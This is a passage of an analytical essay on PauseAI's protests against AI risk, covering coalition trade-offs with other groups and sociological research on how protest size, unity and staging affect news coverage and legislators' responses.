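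Turnout seems to depend heavily on organisers. Miller says that attendance in London has always depended on how much work goes into a protest, and he moved to nearly full-time organising just before the growth began. In San Francisco, a new organiser, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, brought out the March crowd. One of the speakers noticed that most of the marchers had not come to PauseAI's earlier protests, and guessed that timing and branding had made the difference. He thought almost everyone there knew somebody else who was going. Irreplaceable launched only in August, and its founders came from climate groups, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including Stop the AI Race, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US. Irreplaceable's reach across 50 cities owes more to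 those groups' existing networks than to anything PauseAI did in 2023.

The best evidence that early protests mattered is a story Miller told Foot about the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside DeepMind's office in 2023. Alistair Stewart organised it, and only Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller said. Three years later Miller was leading marches of hundreds. That a tiny protest recruited the person who would run the large ones fits PauseAI's argument about recruitment. But it is one case, and someone that committed might have joined the movement some other way.

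The Fukushima comparison therefore fits London best. The chapter there was small but ready when the news changed, and two months later it could bring hundreds of people onto the street. San Francisco had small protests for just as long but gained much less from them, so small protests don't guarantee that a movement will be ready.

### Coalitions and the message

Titotal proposed that people worried about extinction overcome small turnouts by forming coalitions, above all with AI ethics campaigners, whom they had tended to mock. The February march was an attempt at this. In its invitation, PauseAI said it expected the largest protest ever on the risks of AI because groups with different concerns would march together. Fournes told the crowd that when so many different people all say "slow down", it may be time to listen.

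Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement could be a mistake. He argued that demands that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a movement addressing everybody's concerns may drop extinction, which he thinks should be central. He believes that AI safety's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. He thought that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could get hundreds of people to a protest, but that talk of extinction couldn't.

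Accounts of the February march partly support Leicht's argument. Transformer found that protesters often brought up data centres and water, and that one invited speaker, an academic who had won a case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI at all. A first-time protester who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone liked walking with people who shared his fear, and about half the placards carried PauseAI's messages. But he thought most of the speeches were generic left-wing complaints about big technology companies, and he refused to join in chants about "techbros". At the discussion afterwards, people summing up for the groups mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other things. He said he might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not a joint one with a group he disliked.

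Other marchers were happier. One said that the day had exceeded his expectations and increased his trust in PauseAI's organisers. Another started a chant about superintelligence at the front, though the first-time protester never heard it. A full-time PauseAI volunteer argued that the march was for the public and journalists, not for readers of LessWrong, and that the coalition had brought more people without weakening the message much. That is a fair point about the audience, but new allies could also drive some marchers away if the people most worried about extinction avoid joint marches.

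PauseAI could certainly find more people outside its own cause. In a poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Opponents of a single data centre in Pennsylvania gathered 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched in London in February. Signing takes far less effort than marching. But a local official who sees 1,800 names knows which decision the signers want changed, and would find it harder to satisfy 300 marchers with a dozen grievances.

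By the end of 2026 the two sides of the London coalition were holding separate marches. PauseAI's march, on 21 November, kept its message about extinction. Anadolu Agency's Albanian service put the risk of human extinction in the headline of *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, and a 33-year-old marcher told its reporter that he knew his fear of superintelligence sounded crazy and like science fiction. Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion took the same route from the BBC to Downing Street, reusing the name of the February march. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment as reasons to join, and did not mention extinction. Mills reported hundreds of people at that march too.

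McCoy was therefore too pessimistic, at least about London after the September news. PauseAI got hundreds of people to a march about extinction without Pull the Plug as a co-organiser, and so avoided the trade-off that Leicht describes. But a march of several hundred is small for London, and PauseAI may face that trade-off again if it wants to fill Whitehall.

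## What research shows about turnout, coverage and legislators

PauseAI and its critics have argued mostly from personal experience and a handful of historical cases. Sociologists have better data on some of the points in dispute. Since the 1990s, sociologists have compared police records of protests with news coverage, so they know how often reporters ignored a demonstration.

### Turnout and the chance of coverage

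McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of Protest*, matched police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C. in 1982 and 1991 with reports in the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. The estimated size of a demonstration and the amount of media attention its issue was already getting were the best predictors of coverage. A German-language article on Washington demonstrations in the same two years, *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, adds that more than half had fewer than 25 participants and that most got no coverage. Protests about a subject already in the news, such as the Gulf War in 1991, had a better chance of being covered. Sociologists use the term "selection bias" for the news media's tendency to report some kinds of protest and ignore others.

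The most detailed figures come from Brussels. In *From the Street to the Screen*, Wouters (2013) searched the main evening news of a public and a commercial channel for 4,582 protests listed in police archives between 2003 and 2010. Only 11 percent appeared on either channel. Size was the strongest single predictor of coverage. He estimated that a protest with fewer than 26 people had a 4.3 percent chance of coverage and one with more than 5,000 had a 51 percent chance, with other characteristics held at their average.

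PauseAI's own record, in which turnout made little visible difference, doesn't contradict this. By the available counts, its protests in 2023 and 2024 drew between five and about forty people in any one place, while the big differences in Brussels were between protests of dozens and protests of thousands of people.

Wouters mostly used the turnout that organisers expected, because many police files lacked a final count. He argues that this matters little, since journalists also have only the forecast when they decide whether to go. A small group might attract a camera crew by promising a crowd, but Wouters points out that a disappointing turnout is also newsworthy.

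Staging scenes for the cameras helped small protests make up for low numbers. Wouters found that these symbolic actions, such as Amnesty International supporters in orange overalls imitating torture at Guantanamo, had a 17 percent chance of coverage, and that the staging helped small protests more than large ones. The superhero costumes of the campaign against GM crops fit this finding. Disruption, such as blocking traffic or getting arrested, raised the chance to 21 percent. It also led to longer and more prominent reports, which symbolic actions did not.

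Local newspapers are easier to get into. Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, found that two daily papers in Madison, Wisconsin, covered 44 percent of the rallies, marches, vigils and similar protests in official records for 1994. The records included only 49 such protests, in a city of about 200,000, so the figure may not apply to San Francisco or London. Across all kinds of public events, the papers favoured those that involved conflict and those in central places. This gives some support to Elmore's hunch that a protest outside a company's door makes a better story than a crowd in a park.

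In one dissenting source, a draft of *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (2001), Smith, McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a protest's size had "little bearing" on whether the media reported it. Their point was that organisers can't rely on numbers alone and should tie their protest to an issue in the news. The draft probably overstates this, because the group included all three people who wrote the 1996 article and was describing its own earlier findings.

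Later research gives that advice some support. In *Making their mark?*, Wouters and Lefevere studied 1,277 protests that appeared on Belgian television between 2003 and 2019. Most did not change how much attention the news paid to their issue. A considerable share came before a significant rise, especially when attention was already growing, though in those cases some of the rise might have happened anyway. PauseAI's protest during the alarm of September 2026 therefore had a better chance of increasing coverage than its protests in the quiet summer of 2023. But a protest timed to a major event, such as the Bletchley Park summit, can also face competition from the other stories the event generates. Wouters found that weekend protests did better and attributed this to slow news days.

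### What a list of clippings leaves out

A list of press clippings, such as PauseAI's, cannot show how likely a small protest is to get into the news, because it omits the protests that nobody covered. *Size Matters* (Biggs, 2015) reports that protests of 25 people or fewer made up over half of the demonstrations in Washington's police records, but only 7 percent of American demonstrations and 5 percent of British ones in databases that researchers had built from news reports.

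A campaigner who collects news reports of small protests could easily overestimate how often such protests get covered. Brussels police recorded 1,092 protests of fewer than 26 people. If 4.3 percent of them got onto television, the campaigner could collect about 47 reports but would have none from the other thousand or so protests.

PauseAI's list of its protests allows a fairer test. Five or six of the first fifteen entries are known to have won coverage, a far higher rate than the 4.3 percent Wouters found. But that count includes coverage by trade websites and local papers anywhere in the world, while Wouters counted two evening news programmes, so the figures don't show that PauseAI is unusually good at getting coverage.

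Even a complete record of coverage would not show what the protests added. ABC7 would surely have reported the launch of GPT-4o without a protest outside OpenAI, and Fortune would have covered Altman's talk in London. Such reports show that protesters got into a story, but not that they caused it. To measure the protesters' contribution, a researcher would have to compare similar launches and summits with and without protests, and count the reports that mentioned the dangers of AI in each case. The researcher would also need to choose the outlets and dates beforehand. Oliver and Myers, for example, searched from 15 days before each event to 15 days after it. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for protests about AI.

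### How reporters portray a protest

Description bias is slant in how the media portray the protests they report. Smith and colleagues coded 635 reports of the Washington protests. They judged 34 percent mainly episodic, meaning about the event itself, 24 percent mainly thematic, meaning about the issue behind the protest, and 41 percent a mixture. They think thematic reports help a movement more, because earlier experiments had found that people who see episodic news tend to blame individuals for a problem rather than society or government. Wired's opening about a hesitant chant in London was episodic, while Time's interviews with the same protesters were closer to thematic.

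Arrests, violence and counter-demonstrations made reports more favourable to the authorities and more focused on the event than on the issue behind it. So disruption would improve PauseAI's chance of coverage but probably make that coverage less useful.

Only 27 percent of the reports had a noticeable slant, and most of those favoured the protesters. This is encouraging for PauseAI and is some evidence against Richard Ngo's warning before the Meta protest that the press would twist the protesters' words. But Smith and colleagues measured whether a report sided with protesters or the authorities. Their scale might well have rated Politico's report neutral, since it made fun of five people in Brussels without siding with Microsoft.

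### What politicians infer from a crowd

Coverage of protests does seem to influence legislators. In *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found that media coverage of protest in six Western European countries affects which issues members of parliament ask questions about. But asking a parliamentary question takes little effort and falls far short of agreeing to a treaty. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own party.

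The best evidence on how politicians respond to protests comes from an experiment in *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017). The researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians, 65 percent of those they contacted, and showed each of them two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels for a fairer asylum procedure. They kept the demand the same but varied the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, the four elements of Tilly's WUNC. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it. The table gives the average gain from the stronger version of each element, and a dash means no statistically clear effect.

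| Element | Weaker version | Stronger version | Interest | Agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken windows and arrests | Calm and peaceful | – | +0.38 | – |
| Unity | Everyone has a different reason | One clear message | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second in a row, with another to follow | +0.18 (borderline) | – | – |

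These effects are modest. A protest that was strong on everything scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one that was weak on everything. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. Predicted interest ratings ranged from 3.0 for the least sympathetic kind of politician to 9.4 for the most sympathetic. But numbers and unity affected all three ratings, and Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that they worked only on politicians who already agreed. They also suspect that protests have more influence on newer issues than on asylum, about which politicians had long since made up their minds, and AI is a newer issue.

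The main difficulty for PauseAI is that the "small" crowd in this experiment had 500 people, more than most counts of any PauseAI march before November 2026. Every participant saw a report that included a protest, so the experiment can't show whether a protest of thirty people is better than none. The smaller crowd also always fell short of expectations and the larger one always exceeded them, so it's unclear how a politician would react to thirty people when the organisers had promised only twenty.

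The result for unity bears on PauseAI's coalition with Pull the Plug, which roughly doubled the turnout in February 2026. In the experiment, a clear message had about as much effect as a tenfold increase in numbers. If each doubling of a crowd has the same effect, which is a reasonable guess, doubling it would gain only about a third of what a blurred message loses. The comparison is rough, and the less unified protest in the experiment was an extreme case, with some demonstrators marching for peace in Syria. Still, it suggests that PauseAI's narrower march in November 2026 was better suited to influencing legislators than the February one, provided that turnout held up without Pull the Plug as co-organiser, as it seems to have.

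### Who protests and what it costs them

In theories that treat protest as a signal, a legislator might care who is in the crowd. In a model that the political scientist Susanne Lohmann published in 1993, protesting takes effort, and a leader uses turnout to judge how many people are unhappy but discounts the activists who would have come anyway. Most of the crowd at a protest in San Francisco in October 2023 reportedly came from the AI safety community and related communities. Under Lohmann's model, a legislator who knew that would learn very little from such a protest, and much more from one attended by thirty people with no previous interest in AI.

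The work of LaGina Gause, another political scientist, is more encouraging for small groups. Like PauseAI, she treats protest as a sign of sincere concern because it takes effort. She argues that it carries more weight when the protesters have few resources, because protesting is harder for them. *Protest and Opposition Parties' Electoral Strategies* cites her 2022 work for a link between protest and how legislators vote.

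This probably doesn't help PauseAI much. No survey of its members' incomes has turned up, but the people who appear in its coverage include a software entrepreneur, graduate students and a woman with a doctorate. Many of them can probably give up an afternoon more easily than a cleaner who would lose a shift. Exceptions include a London freelance writer who had lost work.

Elmore has argued that even small protests signal commitment, because it is so hard to get people to come. That may be true in her own community, where joining a protest can be awkward, but a legislator who sees a photograph of the protest can't tell that it was awkward to attend. And commitment had the weakest effect of the four elements in the Belgian experiment.

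### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a small protest can help and hurt at the same time. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that concern about AI is widespread among her voters. She also has a rough idea of how likely she would be to see a protest of each size if that concern were widespread and if it were not.

| What she learns of | Chance if concern is widespread | Chance if it is not | Her new estimate that it is widespread |
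|---|---|---|---|
| No protest | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| A small protest | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| A large protest | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| A protest of unstated size | 90% | 50% | 64% |

The second row is based on 200 hypothetical districts, 100 with widespread concern and 100 without. Small protests take place in 30 of the first group and 45 of the second, so concern is widespread in 30 of the 75 districts with small protests, or 40 percent. The last row combines small and large protests because a report that doesn't give the size could be about either.

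The small protest moves her from 50 percent down to 40 percent, but she would fall to 17 percent if she noticed that nobody was protesting. So either PauseAI or its critics could be right, depending on whether she had already noticed the lack of protests. Elmore's "missing mood" argument depends on people having noticed it and concluded that nobody is worried. That may be true of people who follow AI closely. But many of the congressional offices that Felix De Simone visited were new to the idea of losing control of AI, and somebody who has never thought about an issue is unlikely to have wondered why nobody is protesting about it. A small protest could make a legislator like that less likely to think the public is worried, but it would also make her aware of the issue, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

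The last row helps to explain PauseAI's advice to crop its photographs. If a legislator can't tell how big the protest was, her estimate rises to 64 percent. But a legislator who knows that organisers publicise large crowds and hide small ones will take a missing number as a sign of a small protest, and her estimate will fall back towards 40 percent.

The result also depends on the assumption that small protests are more common when few people care. If the chance of a small protest when few people care were 20 percent instead of 45, and the chance of no protest were 25 points higher, a small protest would raise her estimate to 60 percent. Nobody has measured these chances for protests about AI.

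### Whether peaceful protests backfire

Thane Ruthenis worried that fringe-looking protesters would put the public off the cause. The research on peaceful protest is mostly reassuring, but it deals with much larger movements.

Michael Dickens, who writes on the EA Forum, reviewed this research in *Do protests work?* and focused on natural experiments, in which chance makes some protests larger than others. Most of them used rain, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so researchers can compare later votes and opinions between places where it rained on the day of a protest and places where it stayed dry. Five good studies of nonviolent protest, all American, found that it helped the protesters' side. Dickens left one of them, on Black Lives Matter, out of his main analysis because it failed a placebo test, which checks for effects where there shouldn't be any.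 He also found some evidence that violent protests backfire.

Dickens was 90 percent confident that the protests had worked but only about 75 percent confident in his combined analysis. Much of the rest of his confidence came from weaker evidence.

He found the review by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, by far the most useful of those he read, but thought it somewhat overstated the strength of its evidence. In the discussion under its report *Protest movements*, the group defended itself against similar criticism. It put the probability that five studies out of five would find positive results by chance at 0.0003 percent, though the calculation it gives comes to a tenth of that. The calculation assumes that the studies were independent and that studies with disappointing results were as likely to be published. The group was more cautious about its surveys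 of the British public before and after major protests, which it gave its lowest rating for strength of evidence.

Elmore wrote in a comment on Dickens's review that she wouldn't have given the studies much weight if they had found little effect, or a huge one, and that she knew this looked bad. She thought her own model of social change was better and that the studies "should only tweak it", because there are too few historical examples to control for all the differences between them. She also thought the studies defined success too narrowly, since a protest can shift the Overton window without achieving its stated aim. She conceded that she might have emphasised protests too much and done too little to make them grow.

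Elmore is right that these studies reveal little about her own protests, because they compare bigger and smaller turnouts within national movements and measure results in votes and opinion polls. A protest of thirty people in San Francisco wouldn't show up in such data whether it had helped or not. The studies also don't test Ruthenis's fear, because by the time a movement is large enough for rain to make a measurable difference, most people have already heard of its cause. But Elmore's reply also means that her confidence in small protests doesn't rest on this research, so the positive findings shouldn't count as support for it either.

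Dickens set aside laboratory experiments because he doubted that what people say in a laboratory carries over to real life, but these experiments may be more relevant to PauseAI. He cites an analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which combined the results of many such experiments and found that people who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more likely to say they supported the cause. Nearly everyone who hears of a PauseAI protest will also do so by reading an article, and a protest doesn't have to be large to appear in one. These results are therefore the best evidence that peaceful protests don't generally put people off, though they may not hold for an article that, like Politico's, is largely about how few people came.
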